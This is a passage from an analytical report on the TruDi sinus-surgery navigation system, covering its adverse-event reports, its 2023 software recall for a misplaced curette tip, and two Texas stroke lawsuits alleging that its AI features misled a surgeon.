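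The comparison with other makers is less favorable to TruDi. At about 24 reports and 2.4 injuries a year, it would account for roughly one in nine of the reports under this product code but more than one in four of the injuries. Surgeons may use TruDi in riskier operations, or other companies may report more harmless faults, which would lower the share of their reports that involve injuries. TruDi's errors may also have been more dangerous.

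The periods do not match exactly, and some sinus navigation reports may be under other codes. *Image-Guided Surgical Device Failures in Functional Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, another MAUDE study from 2022, searched for neurological navigation devices instead. The FDA warns against comparing devices in this way, and the balloon figure of 43.5% shows why, since the share depends heavily on which kinds of fault people report.

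These aggregates are easy to mistake for TruDi's own totals. DeviceClearance's *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, a page about TruDi's 2023 clearance, shows 1,199 malfunction reports, a number that covers every device under the product code.

### How often these injuries happen anyway

Surgeons sometimes cause these injuries without using navigation. The best published rates for comparison come from operations on tumours at the base of the skull, which are more dangerous than routine sinus surgery.

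*Internal Carotid Artery Injury in Transsphenoidal Surgery* reports eight carotid injuries in more than 6,230 operations through the sphenoid sinus at one neurosurgical centre, or about one in 780. It also cites rates of up to 3.8% from other authors. *The Endoscopic Versus Open Approach for Anterior Skull Base Tumors* cites a review of 56 studies that put the rate of cerebrospinal fluid leaks after skull-base surgery at 7.2%. Surgeons often open the skull on purpose in these operations but normally don't in balloon sinuplasty, so both injuries should be much rarer in sinuplasty, and these rates are best treated as upper limits.

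Injury rates also depend on which operations are counted. A series of 2,015 skull-base operations included seven carotid injuries, a rate of 0.3%. According to *Endoscopic endonasal technique*, this figure understates the risk for some patients, because many of the others had disease in places where the surgeon would not go near the artery. Similarly, a surgeon using TruDi to treat only the sinuses in the cheeks is nowhere near the carotid artery, so including such operations would make strokes look rarer than they are for patients who have surgery on the sphenoid sinus.

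US surgeons perform over 250,000 sinus operations a year, according to *Microdebrider complications in sinus surgery*. TruDi's share of these is not public, but the next table shows what the rate of reported injuries would be under three assumed shares over the 4.2 years after the launch.

| Assumed share of US sinus operations | TruDi operations in 4.2 years | Reported injuries | Reported strokes |
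|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,400 | 1 in 1,040 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 5% | 52,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 10% | 104,000 | 1 in 10,400 | 1 in 52,000 |

Some injuries probably went unreported, in which case the real risks are higher than these. All three stroke rates are well below the carotid injury rate in pituitary surgery, as they should be for such different operations. Whether two strokes are more than expected depends on the normal rate in balloon sinuplasty and on how many operations surgeons did with TruDi. One surgeon performed both operations, which makes the strokes weaker evidence of a general pattern than if they had happened at unrelated hospitals.

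Serious events have also been reported with balloon sinuplasty itself. ENTtoday's *What are common balloon sinuplasty complications* summarizes a 2020 MAUDE study by Hur and colleagues, which found four reported deaths around the time of the procedure, none after 2014. The causes were meningitis, cardiopulmonary arrest, bleeding inside the skull and a seizure. None of the deaths was clearly linked to a technical problem with the surgeon's work or the device. The researchers could not calculate a risk because they did not know how many balloons surgeons had used without trouble.

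### Testing Integra's reply

Integra replies that the reports show only that TruDi was in use, and it is right that they do not establish causation. In some of the 10 or so injury cases, the navigation could have been accurate throughout.

The reply doesn't adequately describe all the reports, though. There were at least 100 reports and about 10 injured people, so the large majority of reports involved no injury that Reuters mentions. Using a device in an uneventful operation is not reportable. Manufacturers submit nearly everything in MAUDE, so most of these reports probably came from the companies behind TruDi. The companies may not have confirmed each fault, but they judged that it would be dangerous if it happened again.

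The recalls also weaken Integra's statement that no credible evidence links TruDi to any alleged injury. Acclarent's 2021 recall named carotid damage and fluid leaks as possible results of the screen showing an instrument in the wrong position. This is evidence that TruDi can cause such injuries, but not that it did so in any of the reported cases. Establishing that would require matching the instrument's lot number to the patient.

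Integra's position on the AI is better supported. Reuters does not cite any TruDi report that names TruSeg or TruPath as a cause. The most common allegation is a wrong instrument position, and the calibration faults are a documented cause of that problem.

The before-and-after figures support the claim that TruDi caused far more trouble, or at least drew far more complaints, after autumn 2021 than before, but they can't show much about why. Even monthly figures would not separate the effect of the AI launch from that of the recall that began six weeks later, since either could produce a jump in reports at the end of 2021. A better test would compare hospitals that installed the new software with hospitals that kept the old version, over the same months and with the same instruments. If position errors rose only in the first group, the 2021 update would be the likely cause, and investigators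 could then examine whether the fault lay in its machine learning or in other code.

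## The 2023 recall of TruDi software for misplacing an instrument tip

In one documented case, a change to TruDi's software did make the screen show an instrument in the wrong place. On 21 September 2023, Acclarent wrote to hospitals running software version 2.3.1 and told them to stop using it with the TruDi Curette, a bendable scraping instrument. The FDA's record of the recall describes "a discrepancy between the actual curette tip location and the location displayed". The agency put the recall in Class 2 and posted it on 20 October 2023 under the number Z-0127-2024. (The FDA numbers recalls by fiscal year, and fiscal 2024 had just begun.)

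The recall covered 141 units in 29 states and Washington, DC. The record lists longer surgery, a cerebrospinal fluid leak, impaired vision and structural damage to the skull base as possible results, but not carotid artery injury or stroke. It does not state that the fault harmed anyone.

The remedy was a new software version, 2.3.2. Acclarent told hospitals not to return their curettes, which suggests that the instruments were sound and the software handled them incorrectly. The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change". Neither Acclarent nor the FDA has published what the change was, or how far and in which direction the icon was off from the real tip.

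Even that short description of the cause is provisional, because the FDA can revise it until the recall ends. The agency still listed the recall as open in September 2026, three years after it began. The FDA defines an open recall as one in which the company has not yet corrected or removed every affected product. Three years is a long time to update 141 systems, so the recall may still be open partly because of unfinished paperwork.

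### From the sensor to the tip

TruDi measures the position of a sensor and has to calculate the position of the tip. In the curette, the two are about 1 cm apart, according to the instrument's August 2020 clearance summary on Innolitics. The software therefore needs to know how far the tip is from the sensor, and which way the instrument is pointing. The calculation can be written as:

tip on the scan = T(p + R·d)

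Here p is the measured position of the sensor, and d is the offset, the distance and direction from the sensor to the tip when the instrument is in a standard position. R rotates that offset to match how the surgeon is holding the instrument. T is the registration, which converts a position in the patient's head into a point on the scan.

Suppose a straight curette points directly into the head and its sensor is 50 mm deep. The software adds the 10 mm offset between the sensor and the tip, and draws the tip at 60 mm. If an update drops the offset, it draws the tip at 50 mm, and the surgeon sees 10 mm of free space that does not exist.

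The next table shows the error that some ordinary programming mistakes would cause with a 10 mm offset. These mistakes are illustrations, and none is known to be the fault in version 2.3.1.

| Mistake | Where the icon would appear | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Offset left out | Behind the tip, at the sensor | 10 mm |
| Offset 2 mm too long | Ahead of the tip | 2 mm |
| Offset applied backwards | Behind the sensor | 20 mm |
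| Direction wrong by 6 degrees | To one side | 1 mm |
| Direction wrong by 30 degrees | To one side | 5.2 mm |

Errors in direction matter more when the sensor is farther from the tip. The Karl Storz curette that Acclarent used as its predicate has its sensor about 6 cm from the tip, so a 6-degree error would move its icon by 6.3 mm. Putting the sensor near the tip also makes the TruDi Curette easier to track after a surgeon bends it, because the sensor and tip move together and the offset between them stays the same unless the bend is in the last centimetre.

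The software also has to identify which instrument is connected. The TruDi Curette has the same sensor, wire, circuit board and connector as the TruDi Probe, a pointing instrument. If an update made the software misidentify one as the other, it could apply the wrong offset even though every component worked. The error would be in a table of settings or a few lines of code.

The curette's clearance included bench tests showing an accuracy of 2 mm RMS or better, but Acclarent ran those tests in 2020 or earlier, so they could not rule out an error introduced by a later software version. A single accuracy figure for the whole system can also hide a problem with one instrument. The summary on Innolitics of TruDi's 2023 clearance describes a simulated operation with "instrument navigation" but does not name the instruments used.

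A surgeon might miss this kind of error. If only the curette's offset is wrong, the registration probe still appears in the right place, so checking the navigation with the probe would not reveal the problem. The surgeon would have to touch a recognizable landmark with the curette itself. Acclarent's *TruDi Curette Navigation Instrument* (2020), a sales sheet, advertised "consistent accuracy in every case and at every angle". It also listed the curette as compatible with Beacon, TruDi's proximity alert, so a misplaced tip could have delayed those warnings.

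Other companies have recalled navigation products over similar errors. In March 2026, Civco Medical Instruments began recalling a tracked needle sensor because a mistake in its inspection and programming could make the screen show the needle tip in the wrong position, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1737-2026*. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0323-2026* describes a September 2025 recall of the surgical navigation software EndoSNAP, in which layers could become misaligned when users rotated one image by a large angle to line it up with another. Both records describe ordinary errors in programming or geometry, and neither mentions AI.

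Six days after Acclarent's recall began, Medtronic started recalling software for its StealthStation S8, a navigation system for brain surgery and other procedures, over a similar fault. FDA put that recall in Class I, the highest risk grade. *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application* lists 2,109 affected US devices.

### Whether the AI features played a part

The FDA's record of the TruDi recall does not mention AI, machine learning, TruSeg or TruPath. By itself, this omission is weak evidence that AI was not involved, since recall records are short and this one barely describes the fault.

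The recall covers only the curette, which suggests that the fault was in the part of the software that handles individual instruments. If TruSeg had mislabelled the scan, the label would have been wrong whichever instrument the surgeon was holding. A bad registration or a distorted magnetic field would also have affected the other tools.

The version numbers also suggest that the introduction of the AI features did not cause the fault. TruSeg and TruPath were already in version 2.3, so that version should have had the fault too if they had caused it, but the recall lists only builds 2.3.1.144 and 2.3.1.166. However, Acclarent may have left out version 2.3 because no hospital was still using it by September 2023.

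The AI project could still have led to the fault indirectly, if programmers improving TruSeg changed shared code and accidentally broke the calculation for the curette. In that case, the trained model would not have produced the wrong position. A court or an engineer could settle this by comparing the code of version 2.3.1 with the versions before and after it.

The recall is stronger evidence than the injury reports that a software update could make TruDi show a surgical instrument in the wrong place. Acclarent acknowledged that this had happened, and the FDA attributed the fault to a software change. But the recall also makes a misplaced icon weaker evidence of an AI failure, because the most likely cause of this one was an ordinary programming error.

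### When hospitals received version 2.3.1

No public document gives the release date of version 2.3.1. Acclarent's manual for version 2.3 dates from March 2022, so 2.3.1 probably came out between then and September 2023. It may have come out earlier, because a manual labelled 2.3 could also cover minor updates. A safer but much wider range starts in October 2020, when version 2.1.1 was current.

The recall covered two builds of version 2.3.1, which suggests that Acclarent issued the version at least twice before it corrected the curette problem. The 141 affected systems appear to have been a minority of those in use, even if many of the 1,198 adapters that Integra recalled in 2025 were spares. A fault limited to one instrument on those systems is unlikely to account for most of the reports that the FDA received on TruDi after 2021.

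Both strokes in the lawsuits happened before the recall. That does not rule out a connection, since a fault exists for some time before a company announces it. The hospitals may have been running version 2.3.1 when the patients had surgery, or that version may not have been released yet.

The instrument is a bigger obstacle. Both patients had balloon sinuplasty, and a balloon or guidewire has its own shape and offset, so an error in the curette's settings would not misplace the balloon's icon. A patient relying on this recall would need to show that the hospital had one of the two faulty builds, and that either the surgeon navigated with a curette or the fault affected more instruments than Acclarent told the FDA.

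MAUDE also does not link the fault to a particular patient. Acclarent has not disclosed whether it discovered the problem through a complaint, an injury or its own tests, and nobody has publicly matched an individual adverse-event report to the recall. The problem codes would be little help in finding one, because a misplaced curette tip could be coded as an incorrect or imprecise reading or as a display problem, and so could a poor registration. In reports on all makers' ear, nose and throat navigation systems from July 2024 to June 2026, BEUDAMED counted 93 uses of the first code and 74 of the second.

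### The other TruDi recalls

Acclarent and Integra have recalled TruDi products five times, each time over the accuracy of what the screen shows. Only the 2023 recall's record lists software as what needed fixing. The table combines the FDA's record with copies of its data from RecallCheck and RegDataLab, two websites that republish recall notices.

| Began | Recall number | Products | Recorded fault | Harms listed | Latest known status |
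|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Z-0824-2020 to Z-0826-2020 | Three lots of suction instruments | Calibration; wrong tip orientation | None | Closed |
| November 2021 | Z-0415-2022 | 1,543 suction instruments | Calibration; position may be inaccurate | Delay, tissue damage, fluid leak, damage to carotid artery or optic nerve | Open |
| September 2023 | Z-0127-2024 | 141 systems, when used with a curette | Software; wrong tip position | Delay, fluid leak, impaired vision, skull-base damage | Open |
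| July 2024 | Z-2507-2024 | 265 suction instruments | Calibration; wrong tip position | None | Open |
| October 2025 | Z-0420-2026 | 1,198 adapters | Some combinations with the patient tracker may be inaccurate | None | Open |

The November 2021 recall began before either stroke and is the only one that mentions carotid damage. But like the 2023 recall, it covers suction instruments, not balloons.

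The first two recalls may be closely related. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z* shows that the 2019 recall covered three lots and began on 6 March. The earliest lot that RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* lists for the 2021 recall is 1903120. If the first six digits are a date, Acclarent made those instruments on 12 March 2019, six days after it started recalling the earlier ones for bad calibration. In that case, either the correction did not work or the company introduced a different calibration error almost immediately, and it took more than two and a half years to recall the later instruments.

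The 2023 and 2025 faults also both depended on which products a hospital combined. The 2023 fault appeared only when a hospital used a particular instrument with a particular software version. The 2025 fault depended on which revisions of the adapter and patient tracker were used together, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing*. A company can easily miss such faults if it tests each part separately, and the number of combinations grows with every new instrument and update.

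The newest TruDi entry in the FDA's list of recalls for this type of device is the adapter recall, which the agency posted on 4 November 2025.

The many similar recall notices are easy to confuse. Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, a page on which the law firm seeks clients, dates recall Z-0127-2024 to October 2025 and attributes it to a software defect. The number and the defect belong to the 2023 recall, but the date belongs to the recall of adapters, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the software fault was new in late 2025. Erin Ralph's lawyer mentioned a recall in court without specifying which one, and it may not be the September 2023 recall, since nothing public identifies it as such.

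## Erin Ralph's stroke and her lawsuit in Texas

In June 2022, Erin Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty at a hospital in Fort Worth, Texas. Her surgeon was Marc Dean, a paid consultant to Acclarent. According to the lawsuit she later filed, Dean was using TruDi to confirm the position of his instruments, and the system "misled and misdirected" him. She alleges that the operation injured a carotid artery, causing a blood clot.

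Ralph had already left the hospital when her stroke became apparent. She went back and spent five days in intensive care. Surgeons removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell, according to a fundraising appeal that Reuters found. More than a year later, the mother of four told a blog that she still had trouble walking without a brace and was working to regain the use of her left arm.

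The delay is consistent with the alleged injury, because a damaged artery wall can send clots to the brain hours or days later. The people in the operating room may therefore have noticed nothing wrong, so their memories may not help much in establishing what the screen showed when the damage occurred.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) dates Ralph's surgery to 23 June 2022, based on a filing in her lawsuit. Ralph told a court that her time to sue would run out on Friday, 21 June 2024. Texas generally gives injured people two years to sue, so that deadline seems to imply surgery on 21 June 2022, but a cautious lawyer would have aimed for the Friday because 23 June 2024 was a Sunday.

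### Surgeon, nerve monitoring or device

On 15 August 2023, Ralph asked a state court for permission to investigate before suing, according to Bishop's *AI Litigation Update*, an article from the law firm Manatt. She relied on Rule 202 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge order a deposition (questioning under oath) before a lawsuit is filed. She wanted to question an Acclarent representative and obtain a broad set of documents and data.

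Justice Brian Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, lists three explanations Ralph was trying to tell apart. Dean might have been negligent, including in how he used the device. The doctor responsible for neuromonitoring, which tracks electrical signals from the nervous system during surgery, might have misread them or failed to pass on a warning. Or the navigation system might have been defective, particularly in its use of AI to map the sphenoid sinus and show the surgeon where he was.

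The table compares what Ralph had by the time of the hearing with the kind of evidence that could test each explanation.

| Explanation | What Ralph had | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's negligence | An affidavit from Dean, and his records | Endoscope video, if anyone recorded it; notes on how he checked the instrument's position |
| Neuromonitoring negligence | A deposition of the monitoring company's representative | The recorded signals and the times of any warnings |
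| Defective navigation | Complaints about the device and news of a recall | The CT scan, the software version, the registration data and any log of positions and alerts |

Ralph's lawyer told the court that this evidence was inconclusive. He said Dean's records showed that the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". That could be because the icon was in the wrong place, because Dean misread an accurate display, or because the display was accurate but did not mark the artery. Dean has conflicting interests, since a faulty device would shift blame from him to a company that paid him.

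The monitoring company's representative indicated that everything seemed to have worked properly. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be true. If the clot formed after the operation, the signals could have stayed normal throughout the surgery, whether the surgeon or the device caused the original error.

### Why the appeals court stopped the deposition

The trial court in Tarrant County granted Ralph's request on 29 April 2024, ordering Acclarent to submit to the deposition by 1 June and to produce the documents. After the judge refused to reconsider, Acclarent asked the appeals court in Fort Worth on 21 May for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring a lower court to correct a serious error. Texas law does not allow an ordinary appeal of a Rule 202 order. The trial court put its order on hold while Acclarent's request was pending.

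On 7 June, the appeals court directed the trial judge to vacate the order and deny Ralph's petition. In a separate judgment the same day, Walker ordered Ralph to pay the costs of the proceeding.

The legal test was whether the likely benefit of the deposition outweighed its burden or expense. Texas courts require the person seeking the deposition to explain why the benefit is greater and to support that explanation with evidence. Walker found that Ralph's petition mostly repeated the wording of the rule. It called the deposition necessary without explaining why she needed it before suing. Walker called her wish to avoid an unjustified suit laudable but held that it was not enough. The court also rejected her lawyer's argument that Acclarent should have to prove the burden.

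Ralph's main evidence was what her lawyer said at the hearing. He said that since Acclarent added AI, surgeons and hospitals had complained of surgeons ending up in the wrong places in the sinus. He also mentioned a voluntary recall that came with little explanation. These statements would have been insufficient even if they counted as evidence, so the court did not decide whether they did. They may even have hurt her case, because Walker treated them as an admission that she already had evidence of defects.

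In that passage, the court was explaining why Ralph did not need more information before suing, not finding that TruDi was defective. Acclarent won on a question of pre-suit procedure, and the court did not decide whether the device was safe, whether its AI worked, or what caused the stroke.

Acclarent had also offered an affidavit naming the supplier of the AI component and addressing whether the FDA had approved the addition of AI. Ralph's lawyer insisted on a deposition, arguing that nothing else would ensure the information was accurate and complete. The court found no support for that argument.

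Ralph seems to have made a mistake in turning down the offer of an affidavit. The public clearance summaries don't show which submission, if any, covered the AI software at its launch, and a sworn answer might have settled this. An affidavit doesn't allow follow-up questions, so Acclarent could have truthfully stated that TruDi had FDA clearance without making clear whether the agency had seen the new features. But Ralph could then have cited whatever the affidavit left out as a specific reason for a deposition, which her petition lacked.

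Another of her lawyer's arguments about cost was that Acclarent specialized in AI and so could simply ask an AI to find the documents. The court replied that electronic discovery is not automatically cheaper or faster.

Yeary (2024), a pro-manufacturer commentator on the Drug and Device Law blog, welcomed the decision. Yeary argues that plaintiffs should have to sue before they see a company's internal evidence, and doubts that Ralph would have accepted similar pre-suit questioning herself. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because an order like the one Ralph won would let people search a company's files without ever suing it.

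Patients may have to accuse a company before finding out whether the accusation is fair. Ralph's petition mentioned Rule 13, under which Texas courts can penalize groundless lawsuits. After the ruling, her risk of a penalty was probably small, since an appeals court had just written that she had evidence of a defect.

### Whether the software made "predictive guesses"

Ralph's lawyer told the trial court that he wanted to know whether Acclarent's own engineers or another company working with them had redesigned the software. He also asked who had made sure it was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses".

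Any segmentation program based on machine learning literally makes such guesses, as does a person outlining thin bone on a scan, so a "yes" to the lawyer's question would not establish a defect. He would have learned more by asking how often the program misplaced the wall of the sphenoid sinus, by how many millimetres, and in what kinds of patients.

Ralph also suspected that AI both mapped the sinus and showed Dean where he was in it, but no public evidence shows that AI calculates the instrument's position. If TruSeg had drawn the sinus wall 3 mm too far out while the tracking was accurate, the instrument's icon would still have been in the right place on the CT image, and only the outline would have been wrong. That error could have contributed to the injury only if Dean relied on the outline, a path drawn by TruPath, or the absence of an alert.

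If the icon itself was wrong, a bad registration, a miscalibrated instrument or an ordinary programming error would be a more likely cause. Ralph could still have a claim against the manufacturer for some of those faults, but it would not be about AI.

### The suit in Dallas County

Ralph then sued Acclarent and other defendants in Dallas County District Court. The case number, DC-24-08801, indicates that she filed in 2024. To meet the deadline her lawyer had given, she would have had to file within two weeks of the appeals court's ruling.

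Acclarent denies her allegations. It also says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it, according to Reuters. This could be a strong defence in Texas, where a company that only sold a product is usually not liable for a defect in it. Exceptions include sellers that helped design the product or actually knew of the defect. The lawyer's question about Acclarent's engineers therefore also bears on whether the company can be held liable.

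The public record is mixed and does not establish who wrote or tested TruDi's machine-learning code. Biosense Webster, then Acclarent's sister company, submitted the 2019 application for the second version of TruDi, and its patent applications describe similar path-finding software. But Acclarent announced the AI features as its own and obtained the 2023 clearance itself.

Dean was not a defendant in the suit as of January 2025, when Ralph asked the judge to compel him to provide evidence as a "nonparty", according to the title of a filing linked by the AI Incident Database. Texas requires an early expert report in malpractice cases and caps compensation for pain and suffering, which can make a claim against a manufacturer more attractive. His absence from the suit therefore does not imply that Ralph considers him blameless.

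Getting evidence from a doctor who is not a defendant can also be difficult. *Appellate Court Upholds Chapter 74* (Faust, 2017) describes a birth-injury case in which the Dallas appeals court blocked such a doctor's deposition because nobody had served him with an expert report. That was a malpractice suit, so the same rule might not protect Dean in a case about a product.

Bishop asks how courts will divide liability between the supplier of an AI component, the manufacturer that adopts it and the medical provider. Under Texas's general method, the jury assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. A defendant can ask the jury to consider someone the plaintiff did not sue, so Acclarent could try to persuade the jury to assign Dean a share. If the icon was wrong but a careful surgeon would have noticed, the jury could divide the blame between Acclarent and Dean.

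The suit was still under way in February 2026, and nobody appears to have reported a verdict, settlement or dismissal since.

### How far federal law blocks the claim

Ralph also wanted evidence early because she feared that Acclarent would move her case to federal court and immediately ask the judge to dismiss it. One possible ground was preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Other device makers have moved cases to federal court and then sought dismissal. In *Riddley v. CooperSurgical, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, a woman sued in a Texas state court after she became pregnant despite having clips surgically implanted to prevent it. The defendants moved the case to federal court and sought dismissal of every claim.

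The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 prohibit states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from the federal requirements or add to them. The prohibition covers lawsuits because a verdict that a device should have had a safer design works much like a state rule requiring that design. Whether federal law blocks a claim therefore depends largely on whether the FDA has already imposed requirements on the design of that particular device.

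In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court considered a failed pacemaker wire that had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The court held that the process did not impose any particular design, because the FDA mainly asked whether the product was equivalent to an older one. All nine justices agreed that the patient could sue over the design, and a majority allowed her other claims too.

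*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite result. A balloon catheter had burst in a patient's coronary artery, but this device had gone through premarket approval, which is much stricter. In that process, the FDA examines evidence of safety and effectiveness and requires the manufacturer to keep to the approved design. The court held, eight to one, that federal law barred the patient's claims. Patients can still sue over such a device if the duty under state law matches a federal one, for instance when a manufacturer departs from the approved specifications.

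TruDi's published clearances all came through the 510(k) process, so *Lohr* is the closer precedent and federal law probably does not bar an ordinary design claim. Ralph's lawyer could have learned how the device was cleared from the FDA's public database, without questioning Acclarent. The appeals court recorded her fear but did not rule on whether it was justified.

Federal law could still limit what she argues about the AI. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred claims that a company had harmed patients by deceiving the FDA during the 510(k) process. Ralph could not win just by proving that Acclarent failed to seek a required new clearance for TruSeg and TruPath. She would need to show that the product was defective under Texas law and that the defect caused her injury.

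Device makers can still raise federal preemption as a defence in Texas. In September 2026, a federal judge there dismissed a family's claims over an allegedly defective heart device because federal law preempted them, but gave the family 28 days to amend the complaint, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (2026). The ruling's relevance to TruDi depends on how the heart device reached the market.

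State law may be the bigger obstacle for Ralph. To prove a design defect in Texas, a plaintiff must normally show that a safer alternative design was feasible and would have prevented the injury or made it much less likely. TruDi's earlier software is an obvious candidate, and one of the two Texas lawsuits alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. But if a bad registration put the icon in the wrong place, the older version could have made the same error. The comparison would help Ralph only if the 2021 update contributed to the error.

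### What a patient needs from the software's maker

A patient can usually get her scans and medical records without suing, but to test the software she also needs the version the hospital was running on the day of her surgery. That version may no longer be on the machine, because hospitals replace software, as those with version 2.3.1 had to do after the 2023 recall.

If Acclarent or its supplier kept the old version of TruSeg, an expert could run Ralph's CT scan through it. A program whose trained model no longer changes should normally produce the same outlines from the same scan and settings. The expert could compare those outlines with the scan to check whether TruSeg had marked the carotid artery or placed the sinus wall correctly. This would test the machine learning directly and be more informative than asking an executive whether the software made guesses.

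Even that test would not establish where the icon was during surgery. The expert would also need the registration data and a record of the sensor positions, if the system saved them. Without those, the expert could not rule out that Dean saw his instrument in the wrong place, even if the software produced perfect outlines in the laboratory.

Now that Ralph has sued, she can request this material through ordinary discovery, so the 2024 ruling probably only delayed her access. The ruling is a more serious barrier for patients who cannot find a lawyer willing to pay for experts before anyone knows whether the software was at fault. Most of these patients could not run the test themselves even if they had the files.

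Other patients and surgeons may never see the evidence Ralph obtains. A protective order already covers Dean's records, and manufacturers commonly ask for similar protection for source code and test results. Texas has an unusually strong openness rule, Rule 76a, which can apply even to evidence not filed with the court if it concerns a probable danger to public health or safety. A journalist or another patient could use the rule to ask the judge to unseal evidence about how TruDi works, though Acclarent could argue that its trade secrets outweigh the public interest.

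## Donna Fernihough's stroke and her federal lawsuit

Eleven months after Erin Ralph's operation, Marc Dean was using TruDi in another balloon sinuplasty when, according to a second lawsuit, a carotid artery "blew". The patient, Donna Fernihough, alleges that blood sprayed all over the room and onto an observing Acclarent representative, and that she had a stroke the same day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) dates the surgery to 19 May 2023.

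The alleged bleeding makes Fernihough's injury easier to investigate than Ralph's. Ralph's stroke became apparent only after she had left the hospital, so the moment of injury is uncertain. If Fernihough's account is right, everyone in the room knew within seconds that she was injured, so investigators could ask what the screen showed at that moment, which instrument Dean was guiding, and whether TruDi had given an alert.

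They may have to rely on people's memories. The clearance summary for version 3 of TruDi, republished by Innolitics, lists archiving patient data as a new function that version 2 lacked. The FDA cleared version 3 two months after the operation, so the hospital was presumably still using version 2. It therefore probably had no built-in way to archive the case, though the workstation may have kept some data on its own disk.

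The Acclarent representative could be an important witness, because someone who knew the product well might have noticed whether the registration looked right or whether TruSeg, the automatic segmentation feature, was running. The representative also had ties to a company that is now a defendant.

FDA rules treat a manufacturer as aware of an event once any of its employees knows about it. If the representative worked for the manufacturer and the event met the reporting threshold, the usual 30-day deadline would have been 18 June 2023. A report from that month would have been written nearly two years before the lawsuit, but one from mid-2025 might only repeat Fernihough's allegations. Reuters mentions FDA reports of both strokes but does not give their dates.

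### What Fernihough alleges

Fernihough sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in the federal court in Fort Worth. Law360's *Kim M. Schmid*, a list of one lawyer's cases, dates the case 16 May 2025. If that is the filing date, she sued three days before the usual Texas time limit would have run out, on the second anniversary of the operation.

Fernihough alleges that in 2021 Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, pushed to put AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", so that the company could claim to have new technology. Hopkins did not respond to Reuters. Even if the allegation is true, a commercial motive does not make a product defective, since companies add most features in the hope of selling more. The motive could matter if Fernihough seeks punitive damages, for which Texas generally requires clear and convincing evidence of fraud, malice or gross negligence. Gross negligence means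 that the company knew of an extreme risk and went ahead anyway.

She also alleges that Acclarent officials approached Dean about the plan and that he warned them of "issues that needed to be resolved". Reuters could not establish whether he gave this warning. The passages it quotes do not identify the issues, so they don't show whether the alleged warning concerned a serious problem, such as the software misplacing the carotid artery, or a lesser one, such as slow loading times.

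The warning could also hurt Fernihough's case. If Dean knew of serious problems in 2021, Acclarent can ask why he was still using the system in 2023, after one of his patients had already had a stroke. In Texas, the maker of a prescription device usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, so a failure-to-warn claim would be difficult to win if Dean already knew of the danger. Dean may have believed that the company had fixed the problems before the launch.

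According to the suit, Acclarent then "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market" and set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of it. To prove that the company lowered a standard, Fernihough would need to show what the standard was before. TruDi had no automatic segmentation until 2021, so that feature may have had no earlier accuracy goal. An internal document showing that Acclarent lowered the goal to 80% would be much stronger evidence than one showing only that it set a goal of 80%.

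Her broadest allegation is that Acclarent knew or should have known that the "purported artificial intelligence" had "caused or exacerbated" TruDi's tendency to be inaccurate. This wording leaves room for other explanations. The AI may have been mostly a marketing label, which would make it less likely to have changed what Dean saw. Or it may have only worsened an older fault that might have been enough to cause the injury by itself. Lawyers often plead alternatives like these before they have seen all the evidence, so the wording doesn't suggest a weak case, but Fernihough will eventually have to commit to one explanation.

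It is unclear how Fernihough learned what happened inside Acclarent in 2021. She may have learned it from Ralph's lawsuit. The AI Incident Database links to a motion from 27 January 2025, less than four months before she sued, in which Ralph asked the court to make Dean hand over evidence. If the story of the warning comes from Dean, its source has first-hand knowledge and a reason to blame the device.

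### What "80% accuracy" could mean

Reuters does not report what Acclarent measured, so the figure's meaning is unclear, though it sounds alarming for a device used next to the brain.

One common way to test segmentation software is to compare its outline of a structure with an expert's. The Dice score measures how much the two overlap:

Dice score = 2 × shared area ÷ (software's area + expert's area)

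A score of 100% means the outlines match exactly, and 0% means they do not overlap. If the carotid artery appears on one slice of a scan as a circle 5 mm wide, and the software draws a circle of the same size about 0.8 mm to one side, the score is about 80%. That offset is smaller than the average error of TruDi's tracking in simulated use.

The same score allows a larger error on a larger structure. An eye is about 24 mm wide, so the software's circle could be 3.8 mm off and still score 80%. That error could matter a great deal to a surgeon working beside the thin wall of the eye socket.

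The score also does not show where the mistake is. If the software traced two-thirds of an artery's length perfectly and missed the other third, it would score 80% by volume, the same as for the harmless 0.8 mm shift. A surgeon working near the missing third would get no alert from TruSeg.

Accuracy could instead mean the share of structures that the software labels correctly. If the software labels ten structures on each patient's scan, gets each one right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes independently, only 11% of scans would have no errors. For 80% of scans to have no errors, it would need to get each structure right about 98% of the time. A document could describe either goal as "80% accuracy".

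The 80% figure might also refer to distance. A company could require the software to place 80% of anatomical landmarks within 2 mm of where an expert puts them. If the errors follow the same pattern as in the earlier worked example, this goal is stricter than TruDi's tracking specification of 2 mm RMS, under which only 61% of positions would be within 2 mm. For TruPath, 80% could instead mean that one path in five crosses bone, which would be very hard to defend.

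According to the suit, Acclarent set the goal before integrating the technology into TruDi, so the finished software may have done better or worse. The test report would be more useful than the goal, especially if it included separate results for the carotid artery and for patients with unusual anatomy. It would also need to identify who drew the reference outlines, because two experts rarely outline a small structure in exactly the same way.

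Even a poor result would not show what went wrong in Fernihough's operation, because TruSeg could mislabel one structure in five and still have marked her carotid artery correctly. An excellent average would not rule out an error in her case either.

### Dean's role and payments

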